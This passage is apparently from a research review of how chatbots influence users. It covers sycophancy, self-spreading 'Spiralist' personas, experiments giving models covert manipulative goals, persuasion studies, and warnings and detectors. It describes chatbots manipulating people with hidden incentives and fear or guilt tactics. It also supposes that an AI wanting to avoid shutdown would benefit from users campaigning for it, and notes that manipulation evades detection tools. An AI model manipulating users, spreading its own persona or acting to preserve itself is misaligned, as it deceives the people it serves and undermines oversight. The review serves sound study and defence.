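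In this model, a manipulator that copies a sycophant makes people more certain of what they already thought. If few of them held the target belief beforehand, few will hold it afterwards. The task is weak evidence of how strong such effects are in a long personal conversation, because it was abstract and took about five minutes, nobody had anything at stake, and real chatbots do more than choose examples.

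### Spiralism

In the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 15.3% of the users'. This gap suggests that the chatbots weren't just repeating what users had said, although some of it may come from chatbots writing longer messages, which have more room for a delusional claim.

Futurism's *Hammer of Witches* describes tests in which Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 added a good deal of invented material to a simulated user's delusions. In one test, Grok said a double was probably haunting the user, cited a fifteenth-century treatise on witches, and recommended driving an iron nail through the mirror while reciting a psalm backwards.

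*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) presents evidence that some chatbots were pulling users in a common direction, rather than inventing something different for each one. Adele Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts and found many users who said that they had "awakened" their chatbot. The personas that these chatbots adopted were very similar. They wrote about spirals, recursion, consciousness and their own self-awareness, and used the same alchemical symbols. Lopez calls the resulting quasi-religious outlook Spiralism.

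Many users then published manifestos that the chatbot had written, started online communities or campaigned for AI rights. They also shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", files that would let a persona reappear in another conversation or on another company's model. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that about 30% of these personas went on to launch some project.

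Lopez gives two main reasons to think that the models supplied the direction. First, the users had little in common, and included grandmothers, teenagers, successful software developers and people who had once sneered at AI. Second, users were upset to find other people posting what they had thought were their own private insights, which suggests that the themes arose independently in most cases. The vast majority of cases started with GPT-4o. The model had been available since May 2024, but cases became common only at the beginning of April 2025, several weeks before the sycophantic update. Lopez suspects that an earlier update, from late March, was responsible.

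Each of these observations has another possible explanation. Users may have copied one another, since they were sharing seeds for this purpose. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half produced the right sort of persona, even in GPT-5. A spreading fashion would also produce a sudden rise in cases. Users who differed in age and occupation may still have shared an interest in mysticism, which Lopez lists among the strongest predictors, along with mental illness and heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics. Lopez also found personas that opposed Spiralism, and thought these were simply mirroring their users.

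Copying doesn't easily explain why some people believed that others had stolen their ideas, unless they had forgotten where they first saw those ideas. The pattern also overlaps with clinical reports, which don't come from Reddit searches. According to *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), delusions in the reported cases cluster around messianic revelations, the belief that the AI is sentient, and intense romantic attachment to it, and the AI often becomes the object of the delusion. Anyone who talks to a machine for weeks might start to wonder whether it is conscious, so users could have arrived at that theme on their own. It is harder to explain why so many of them would arrive at spirals. GPT-4o most likely had some tendency of its own toward these themes, which was strongest with users who already liked them.

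The personas could be drawn to certain themes without aiming at anything. Lopez considers whether they spread themselves deliberately, but thinks it more likely that most of them stumbled on behaviour that happened to spread. A commenter on Lopez's post similarly argues that, whether or not AIs are sentient, the versions that spread best will be those that claim to be sentient and to deserve rights. If one persona in a hundred asks its user to post a manifesto, a search of Reddit will find those personas, and they will look far more purposeful than the rest.

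Another commenter objected to describing users as the hosts of a parasite. The commenter argued that users who believed a sentient being was in distress would naturally post strange texts to help it, and that this belief explains their behaviour better than any property of the texts. Lopez replied that many users were also motivated by a sense of their own importance, which the AI had instilled and reinforced. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, notes that the idea of parasitism had so far mostly been used to describe the phenomenon, and asks what the idea would predict.

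Spiralism weakens the conclusion one might draw from the number task. If Lopez is even partly right, many people came to hold beliefs they hadn't brought to the conversation, and some put months of work into promoting them, so accidental influence isn't limited to hardening what users already think. But the direction of that influence seems to have come from the model's habits, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o could have drawn the same people just as easily into an unrelated cause such as tax reform.

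The habits happen to serve some goals. An AI that wanted to avoid being shut down would benefit if users believed it was sentient, felt responsible for it and campaigned on its behalf, as some of GPT-4o's users did. For that goal, and for an AI that doesn't mind which users it wins over, the accidental cases provide a minimum worth worrying about. But if an AI needed a particular engineer to disable a monitoring system, the influence seen in the spiral cases would not move anyone toward doing that.

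## What a deliberate goal adds to a chatbot's influence

Researchers can test deliberate influence by giving a chatbot a goal and measuring whether people move toward it. In several such experiments people did, including many who started on the opposite side. Untargeted flattery is unlikely to achieve that, because it mostly leaves people on the side they were already on. But it is hard to say how much the goal itself adds, because researchers have mostly compared chatbots that have a goal with each other, with written material, or with no conversation, rather than with chatbots that have no goal.

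### Google DeepMind's nine studies

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed test of manipulative tactics. It reports nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each country had one study on public policy, one on finance and one on health. Participants considered a policy such as reforming India's farm subsidies, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. For example, one sleeping aid worked quickly but left some users groggy the next morning, while the alternative was slower and gentler.

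Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. One group then talked to a version of the model that had a covert goal, such as turning them against the policy, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked to a version that had a covert goal but no such instructions, and the researchers told this version not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A third group read a set of cards instead of talking to an AI, and the cards were also slanted toward one side. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment to buy a trial of the supplement.

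In the policy studies, another language model checked the chatbot's replies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version with tactics and 8.8% from the version with only a goal. These rates are approximate because the checking model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of harder ones.

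The table shows how often people's views moved in the intended direction, as percentages calculated from the published counts. A view was "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already on the intended side moved at least halfway to that end of the scale. It "flipped" if someone on the other side crossed the midpoint.

| Outcome | Goal and tactics | Goal only | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
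| Policy: strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance: strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health: strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In public policy, both versions of the chatbot changed more views than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly on any measure. Given the number of participants, the manipulative tactics could have lowered the rate of flipped views by about 3 points, raised it by about 10, or had any effect in between. That range weakens the LessWrong review's use of this research as evidence that such tactics add nothing.

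The tactics had some clear effects in the other two subjects. In finance, they significantly increased the share of people whose preference grew stronger, but not the share who switched funds. In health, they significantly increased both strengthening and switching. Akbulut and colleagues compared the two versions on 12 outcomes, four for each subject. The version with tactics did significantly better on three, all of which measured beliefs rather than actions. It was also at least slightly ahead on the other nine, which makes a small benefit more likely than none, although the outcomes overlap because the same people contributed to several of them.

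The health results may reflect a dull chatbot more than successful manipulation. The goal-only version was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences. Participants found it repetitive and rated its helpfulness 2.7 out of 5 on average, compared with about 4.3 for the same version in the policy studies. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health may have made it stick closely to its script. The version with tactics scored about 3.2 for helpfulness, so the extra instructions may have helped partly by making a stilted model livelier. The health cards, which looked like customer reviews, were also unusually persuasive.

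People's actions changed less than their beliefs. In finance, about 60% of people in each chatbot group risked a small bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. More people signed a petition after talking to either version of the chatbot about a policy, but they weren't significantly more likely to donate. In health, neither version made people significantly more likely to pay for the supplement or ask to see an adviser. Participants in India were more willing than those in other countries to act on their views about policy and health, although their views strengthened less often.

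People changed less in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and tended to change more where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the media and other sources. These are only correlations. The chatbot may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped.

None of the participants in the nine studies talked to a chatbot that was merely sycophantic, or to a neutral one. The studies therefore can't show how much a deliberate goal adds to the influence of sycophancy, which the lower-bound argument depends on. Flattery wasn't one of the eight tactics, so both versions of the chatbot could have flattered people without affecting the reported rates.

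The results count against the simple version of the resistance argument, that manipulative tactics usually backfire. More than tripling the share of replies that contained these tactics didn't make the chatbot less effective. But the conversations were short, and participants had to complete at least five exchanges, so they had less opportunity to leave than an ordinary user who becomes suspicious.

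### Hidden goals in everyday advice

A smaller experiment did include a chatbot without a hidden goal. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to imagine making a purchase, such as a fitness tracker, or dealing with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

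One version tried to help the user. Another had the hidden goal of steering the user to a particular harmful option. A third had the same goal and a list of established manipulation strategies, such as guilt trips and charm.

The hidden goal made people much more likely to switch to a harmful option. In the financial scenarios, they switched in 61.4% of cases with the goal-directed chatbot and 28.3% with the helpful one. The paper's abstract gives these figures as 62.3% and 35.8%, which is still a large gap. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%. Adding the list of strategies didn't increase the rate in either type of scenario, but it seemed to make the chatbot easier to catch. In the financial group, 28.9% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% when the chatbot had only the goal.

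The gap between the groups combines the harm one chatbot did with the good the other did, so it doesn't directly measure what a goal adds. The helpful chatbot was also steering people, toward the good option. In the financial scenarios, people switched to that option in 31.7% of cases with the helpful version and 5.3% with the goal-directed one. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues similarly combined the effects of flattery and criticism.

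The instructions for the goal-directed version awarded it 100 points if the user chose the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. They also told it to consider, before replying, the vulnerabilities that might go with the user's personality. It is therefore better described as a chatbot told to manipulate people by any method than as one that merely preferred an outcome.

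The participants had few existing preferences to defend, since the products were imaginary and had no brand names. Even under the resistance argument, people with no strong preference will often take advice they asked for. The experiment supports this, but it is weaker evidence that a chatbot could talk people out of something they care about.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic questions. In the study, 1,035 people each chose something they might ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing or whether companies can be trusted with their data. GPT-4o then answered with a harmful hidden incentive, a beneficial one or none. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that someone's belief would shift in the harmful direction.

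Shen and colleagues also ran several existing tools for detecting manipulation on the transcripts. Most of the ratings barely correlated with how far a person's belief had moved. The best, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated at only 0.14. Like the DeepMind results, this suggests that counting manipulative phrases is a poor way to estimate how much a chatbot influences people.

The chatbot in this experiment could use flattery, so the results can't separate the influence of its incentive from the influence of agreeable talk. A later experiment, which used a similar chatbot to test a warning system, has the same problem. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) found that people who saw warnings moved 78% less toward the chatbot's harmful objective than people who saw none. But everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot with a harmful objective,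 so the results don't show how far an ordinary one would have moved them.

### Political persuasion

The largest experiments on deliberate influence are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, participants moved an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale toward the position the model argued for. Those who initially disagreed with that position moved 15.2 points.

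The researchers gave the models eight instructions. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Some methods from psychology and campaigning did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. The number of checkable claims a model made explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the experimental conditions.

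Fact-checking rated 19% of these claims as inaccurate, and the most persuasive models and instructions tended to be the least accurate. But the inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made them persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive.

Facts also mattered in experiments on elections. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates in the US, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the US experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than political advertisements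 usually achieve. Opponents of the candidate moved more than supporters did. Of the 27 strategies the researchers looked for, supplying factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals were less persuasive.

According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in these election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. They were still influenced, which counts somewhat against the idea that people resist influence once they recognise it. Because the aim was open, much of the influence was presumably rational persuasion, so the results are harder to use as evidence about manipulation. An AI with a covert goal could also use rational persuasion if good evidence supported what it wanted, but there may be few honest arguments for handing over a password.

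Hackenburg and colleagues also tested how much an AI could gain by searching for more persuasive replies. Under the stronger version of the lower-bound argument, this gain should be large. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive, but commercial ones only about 0.6 points more. Combining the best model, instructions, training and personal tailoring would produce an estimated effect of 15.9 points, about 70% more than the average.

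So aiming more carefully increased the effect of a nine-minute conversation, but not many times over. The search was limited, since the chatbot chose only among replies to the same instructions and couldn't plan a whole relationship with the user. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points, and that changes in how developers refine a model after its initial training could add more.

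One comparison suggests that ordinary product development can make a model more persuasive. When both were told to persuade people, the 27 March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more effective than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Adele Lopez suspects that a late-March update set off the wave of Spiralist personas. Nobody has shown that training for users' approval caused either change, but if it did, a company could be making a model better at pursuing a goal without giving it one.

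### Comparing a goal with sycophancy

The sizes of these effects can't be compared with those of sycophancy, mainly because the two kinds of experiment define movement differently. Studies of sycophancy usually measure whether people move further toward their own side, whereas studies of persuasion measure whether they move toward a side that the experimenter chose. For example, a goal moved people by 9.4 points out of 100 in one experiment, and flattery made people feel more in the right by one point out of seven in another, but converting both results to the same scale wouldn't make them comparable.

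Suppose that flattery moves everyone S points further in the direction they already lean, and that a share p of them already lean toward the manipulator's target. Flattering everyone then changes the average view, measured toward the target, by

pS − (1 − p)S = (2p − 1)S

If S is 5 points and half of the people already lean toward the target, the average doesn't move. If only 30% do, it moves 2 points away from the target. A manipulator could avoid this by flattering only the people who already lean its way, but the average would then move only pS, or 1.5 points, toward the target. A 5-point effect in a sycophancy study can therefore move the average much less than 5 points toward a manipulator's goal.

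*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment on 30 kinds of decision in which sycophantic advice moved people away from their initial leaning. The researchers measured whether the advice pushed people who leaned in opposite directions further apart, compared with people who had no chat. Ordinary advice brought them closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and even a version told to be more sycophantic didn't push them apart. The same model might still have moved many people if the researchers had given it a target.

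People's starting beliefs also affect the size of the results. Someone who begins at 80 on a 100-point scale can move up only 20 points but down 80, so a persuader arguing against their view has more room to shift it than a flatterer who agrees with it. How firmly people hold a view matters too. Lin and colleagues found effects of 2 to 3 points when chatbots argued about Harris and Trump, but more than 10 points when they argued about a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most voters had probably thought much less about the proposal than about the candidates. A difference in effect between flattery about someone's own quarrel and persuasion about an unfamiliar policy could easily be due more to the topic than to the method.

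The time scales also differ. Most goal-directed experiments consist of one short conversation, sometimes with a follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third did. Such persistence is good evidence that the changes weren't just politeness toward the chatbot. But these results measure how well the effect of one conversation lasts, while the main worry about sycophancy is the effect of conversations that continue for weeks.

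There is little evidence on the effects of repeated attempts to persuade someone. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults discuss one topic, such as climate change, with a language model once a week for four weeks. Their convictions stayed largely stable, which somewhat supports the resistance argument. However, the study's website offered ready-made replies that challenged the model, such as asking whether it was sure, so it may have encouraged more scepticism than an ordinary chatbot does. The title's claim about susceptible people also rests largely on participants' own estimates of how much their opinions had changed.

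Such estimates may be unreliable. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people talked to a chatbot tuned to shift their moral judgements and to a control chatbot, and found the two about equally likeable and convincing. The researchers conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, which is possible, but people can notice that a chatbot is pushing them and still like it.

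A fair comparison would test a sycophantic chatbot and one with a deliberate goal in the same experiment, with the same topics and the same measure of opinion. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues partly did this by including a chatbot that challenged users. It had the same instructions on tone as the sycophantic one, but it questioned whatever the user believed and had no fixed target of its own.

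*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of a deliberate goal. People had voice conversations with a model that either took no side or argued that something had gone "too far" or "not far enough". Some versions of the model were sycophantic and others weren't. Sycophancy made people feel that the model was more aligned with them, and this effect was stronger when the model took a side.

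When the model took a side, sycophancy did not have a similarly stronger effect on how persuasive people thought it was, even though their opinions had actually changed by different amounts. The researchers take this as a sign that how persuaded people feel can differ from how much their views actually change. They also suggest that sycophancy offset the disagreement that arguing a position can create. If that is right, sycophancy can help a chatbot achieve a goal even when flattery alone would not.

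## Whether suspicion protects people from chatbots

The resistance argument depends on people becoming suspicious when a chatbot tries to steer them, and on suspicion protecting them better against steering than against flattery. Researchers have mostly tested these two claims separately, so judging the argument means comparing experiments that differ in other ways too.

### Noticing flattery

People can recognise degrees of flattery when asked to look for it. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) defined five levels of validation in AI replies, and participants rated the replies as more sycophantic as the level rose. Their trust was highest somewhere in the middle of the range.

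People may recognize flattery more by its compliments than by its agreement. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people talk to a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and that either adapted its position to the user's or kept its own. Adapting its position made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and lowered users' trust in it, but made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and raised their trust.

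Users in ordinary conversations are not asked to look for sycophancy. Naveed and Fain found that people gave an ordinary model and the sycophantic versions similar ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust. The version that put accuracy first scored lower on respect (3.66, compared with 4.47 for the strongly agreeable version). Cheng and colleagues found descriptions of the chatbot as objective or unbiased in 7% of participants' written comments about the sycophantic chatbot and 8% of those about the other one. This analysis was small and exploratory, and it misses anyone who thought the chatbot was objective or unbiased but did not write it down.

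A single reply often contains little evidence of sycophancy. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, then asked again after stating a preference opposed to each model's usual verdict. They counted a reply as sycophantic if the verdict flipped. The best detector they trained to spot these replies from the text alone averaged 70 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Language models without this training scored 54 and 59. The task was unusually hard because the researchers had told the 17 models not to mention the user's preference. Users know their own preferences, but like the detectors, they can't see what the chatbot would have told someone who wanted the opposite.

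### Noticing a hidden aim

People don't reliably notice a hidden aim either. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, most people in the financial scenarios didn't mention an ulterior motive unprompted. Smith and colleagues asked directly about bias, after 250 people had taken advice from a chatbot with a harmful objective and seen no warnings. They rated the advice's bias at 4.30 out of 7 on average, barely above the midpoint. Their beliefs had moved 15.3 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's objective.

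Smith and colleagues had also interviewed 12 people who used an earlier version of this chatbot. That version was often so overt that they recognised its intent, and the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment. How often people notice manipulation therefore depends a good deal on how overt it is, and a rate measured with one chatbot won't apply to another.

In the best-known field test, University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview between November 2024 and March 2025 without users' knowledge. People on the forum post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. In some, the AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In some, it tailored its arguments to personal details, such as age and politics, that another model had inferred from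 the person's posting history. The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reported that these comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments did, and that no user had raised the concern that an AI was writing them.

None of the forum's users had agreed to take part, and its rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and they made it public in April 2025. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish, so the results never went through the checks that come with publication.

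Even if the figures are right, they are weaker evidence than they seem. People who post on r/changemyview have invited others to change their minds, and awarding a delta is a public courtesy as well as a report of a changed belief. The invented life stories may also account for some of the persuasion. The lack of accusations is weak evidence that nobody was suspicious, because the forum forbids users to accuse one another of arguing in bad faith. The experiment is also a poor test of the resistance argument, because users knew that commenters were trying to persuade them but didn't know that the commenter was an AI. Users of a manipulative assistant would know that it was an AI but not that it was trying to persuade them.

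### The Cognitive Trojan Horse

Maynard's Cognitive Trojan Horse hypothesis is that chatbots may not arouse suspicion because their fluency and patience look like signs of knowledge and goodwill. He calls such qualities "honest non-signals" because a chatbot really has them, but they don't mean what they would in a person. People have learned to discount claims they can see are easy to make, such as advertising slogans, but a chatbot's reply looks as though it took effort.

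He describes four ways this could weaken people's defences. Fluency makes statements feel true. Warmth and apparent expertise prompt the trust that a kind expert would deserve, although the chatbot loses nothing if its advice is bad. Users may also let a chatbot evaluate claims for them, for instance by asking it whether an argument is sound. Finally, training produces sycophancy without any strategy behind it, so the flattery may lack the signs that give human flatterers away.

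Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable. They use chatbots more, may overrate their ability to spot problems, and are better at justifying what they have come to believe. A programmer might catch every function name the chatbot invented but not notice that it had decided how to frame the problem. But experience could equally make them better judges, and nobody has tested which effect is larger.

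The hypothesis as a whole is also untested, and some of the evidence for it has other explanations. Maynard cites the political experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues as consistent with it, but the chatbots in those experiments persuaded people mainly by supplying facts. People may have weighed the facts and found them convincing, which would mean their vigilance was working. Sun and Wang's results only partly fit the claim about flattery, because the complimentary chatbot that kept adapting its position lost trust.

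Maynard expects users to become vigilant again when someone warns them that a system may be misleading them, or when they know the stakes are high, can see its errors, or compare it with other sources. He doesn't apply the hypothesis to deliberate manipulation, but the same qualities that lower people's guard against flattery would presumably also lower it against steering. That would narrow the difference that the resistance argument relies on.

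### Warning people about sycophancy

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of warnings about flattery. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that treated whatever they had done as justified. Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout, and a fourth saw none. The first group's banner said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second group's added that the chatbot might agree with and validate them even when they were wrong. The third group's also said that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

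The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The table shows the effects of the other two labels in standard deviations, compared with no label.

| Measure | Sycophancy label | Label that also mentions harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in its honesty and ethics | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
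| Feeling in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Only the effects in the first four rows are statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence on them.

The gap is less clear than the title suggests. Perceived objectivity fell by 0.11, and the feeling of being in the right fell by nearly as much, 0.08 or 0.09. The researchers had also decided in advance to call a label ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. Neither label met that test for the feeling of being in the right, since the true improvement could be as large as 0.19 or 0.20. Only the longer label met it for willingness to repair.

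The sycophantic chatbot's influence in this experiment is also unknown, because every participant talked to it. The earlier studies that included a neutral chatbot found that flattery had effects of about 0.2 standard deviations or none at all. If a label halved an effect of 0.2, the change would be 0.1, which this experiment could easily have missed.

A preprint by Ye, Kraut and Rathje, *Individual-Level Interventions against Sycophantic AI Reduce Its Appeal but Not Its Persuasiveness*, found a wider gap. In its pooled results, measures aimed at individual users lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.23 standard deviations but attitude change by only 0.04. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite work by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels failed to stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions. Three studies now point in the same direction, so brief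 warnings probably do little against sycophancy, though they may have some effect.

One explanation Ibrahim and colleagues suggest is that a warning affects people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery works through the feeling of being understood. Neither label reduced that feeling. They point to an older marketing study in which flattery kept influencing people who had recognised it as insincere. They also suggest that people may accept that a bias exists but assume it affects others.

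Some people notice sycophancy and don't mind it. In reviewing studies of this, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) quotes one user who described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

### An ideal reasoner who knows about the bias

Allan Brooks came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him, but the spiral continued. Chandra and colleagues report the same suspicion in Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, took more ketamine on a chatbot's advice and cut ties with his family. Wishful thinking might explain these cases, so Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether someone free of it would be safe.

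In the model, a user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which they are, and starts out 50% confident that they are. In each round she says "safe" or "dangerous" with probabilities that match her current confidence. The chatbot then looks at two new facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random. The user then updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

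Each time the chatbot reports a fact, a user who believes it is impartial shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 toward whichever side the fact supports. If she starts at even odds, she becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once she has heard 12 more misleading facts than accurate ones. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Users almost never became that sure of the falsehood with an impartial chatbot, but half of them did with a completely sycophantic one.

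Stopping the chatbot from inventing facts helped but didn't solve the problem. Suppose that it is always sycophantic but always truthful. When the user voices the false belief, at least one of the two facts supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). When she voices the true one, the chatbot has nothing but misleading facts to offer 16% of the time (0.4²). If her confidence in the falsehood is q, the chance that the next fact supports it is

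0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q

This passes one half when q, her confidence in the falsehood, is about 0.71. Above that, the truthful chatbot is more likely to strengthen her belief than to correct it, even though most of the facts are evidence against the falsehood.

Chandra and colleagues then told the user everything about how the chatbot works except the value of π, which she had to infer from its replies. She spiralled far less often, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5 she still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5 the risk fell, because a chatbot that agrees with everything is easy to recognise as sycophantic. A truthful sycophant was more dangerous to this user than one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

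Chandra and colleagues stress that the informed user remains vulnerable, but a general property of Bayesian reasoning keeps her risk small. If she understands how her evidence arises, she is wrong at most 1 in 100 of the times she becomes 99% sure of something. So if she starts from even odds, she can become 99% sure of the falsehood in no more than 1 in 99 conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. The uninformed user's risk ran as high as one in two. In this model, suspicion protects people very well, though Chandra and colleagues rightly add that a small remaining risk matters when a billion people use chatbots.

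They also describe the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well humans could do, but that isn't quite right, because the modelled user can't consult anyone else or leave the conversation. A stubborn person who ignored the chatbot altogether would never spiral, and Brooks began to recover when he consulted a different chatbot.

The model also doesn't test whether suspicion protects people from strategic manipulators. Chandra and colleagues compare their result to a theory of persuasion by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, in which the persuader has a fixed aim. In their standard example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor commits to an investigation that, out of every 100 defendants, flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works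 and correctly concludes that a flagged defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, but still convicts all 60, twice as many as are guilty.

### Warning people about persuasion

Warnings have worked better in experiments on deliberate persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 3,208 people in total, in which brief warnings reduced the persuasive effect of AI by 48%. The reduction was similar across topics. In the second experiment, a general warning worked about as well as a specific one, so people may not need to know which tactic to expect. The remaining effect is consistent with the election experiments in which people knew the AI's purpose and were still persuaded.

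A longer kind of training has also shown some benefit. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model going through the usual stages of training and see how such models can learn to use emotional appeals. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. The 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated cause, or promoted a hotel.

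The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, though the true reduction in odds could be from about 4% to 65%. If half of the control group had been persuaded, a 42% reduction would mean that about 37% of the trained group were. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups before they used the chatbot, so the tutorial doesn't seem to have worked by making people trust AI less. Together with the label experiment, this suggests that trust ratings don't reliably show whether a defence works.

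The strongest protection came from DISARM, an interface that Smith and colleagues built. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displays a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on it tags each reply that uses a manipulative tactic, and the user can click to see the tactic highlighted, with an explanation of how it works and the hidden incentive behind it. The 238 people who had DISARM moved 3.3 points toward the chatbot's objective, compared with 15.3 for those without it, and rated the chatbot's intentions and ethics much lower.

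Even with this help, people seldom challenged the chatbot. Fewer than 1 in 20 of their messages questioned its motives, and about 40% showed no resistance, although the count includes messages sent before the first warning. Those who argued about the substance tended to change their views less, but they may have been more sceptical from the start.

DISARM worked this well because the researchers had the chatbot write down its tactic and incentive before each reply, and the interface showed them to users. A real manipulator would not disclose this information, so it would have to be inferred from the text. When the researchers tried to identify the tactics that way, two of them agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels matched theirs barely better than chance. The 78% reduction therefore shows how much suspicion can help when users are accurately told what to suspect, but there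 is no reliable way yet to give them that information.

### Suspicion of flattery and suspicion of steering

At face value, these results support half of the resistance argument. Warnings removed roughly half or more of the effect of deliberate persuasion in the political and DISARM experiments, but little of the effect of flattery. Some of this difference comes from the warnings themselves, since a banner is much weaker than a running commentary on every reply. The brief political warnings are more comparable to the banner, and they still reduced the chatbot's influence more. But those participants were discussing politics rather than their own quarrels, and no one has tested the same warning with both a flattering and a goal-directed chatbot in one experiment.

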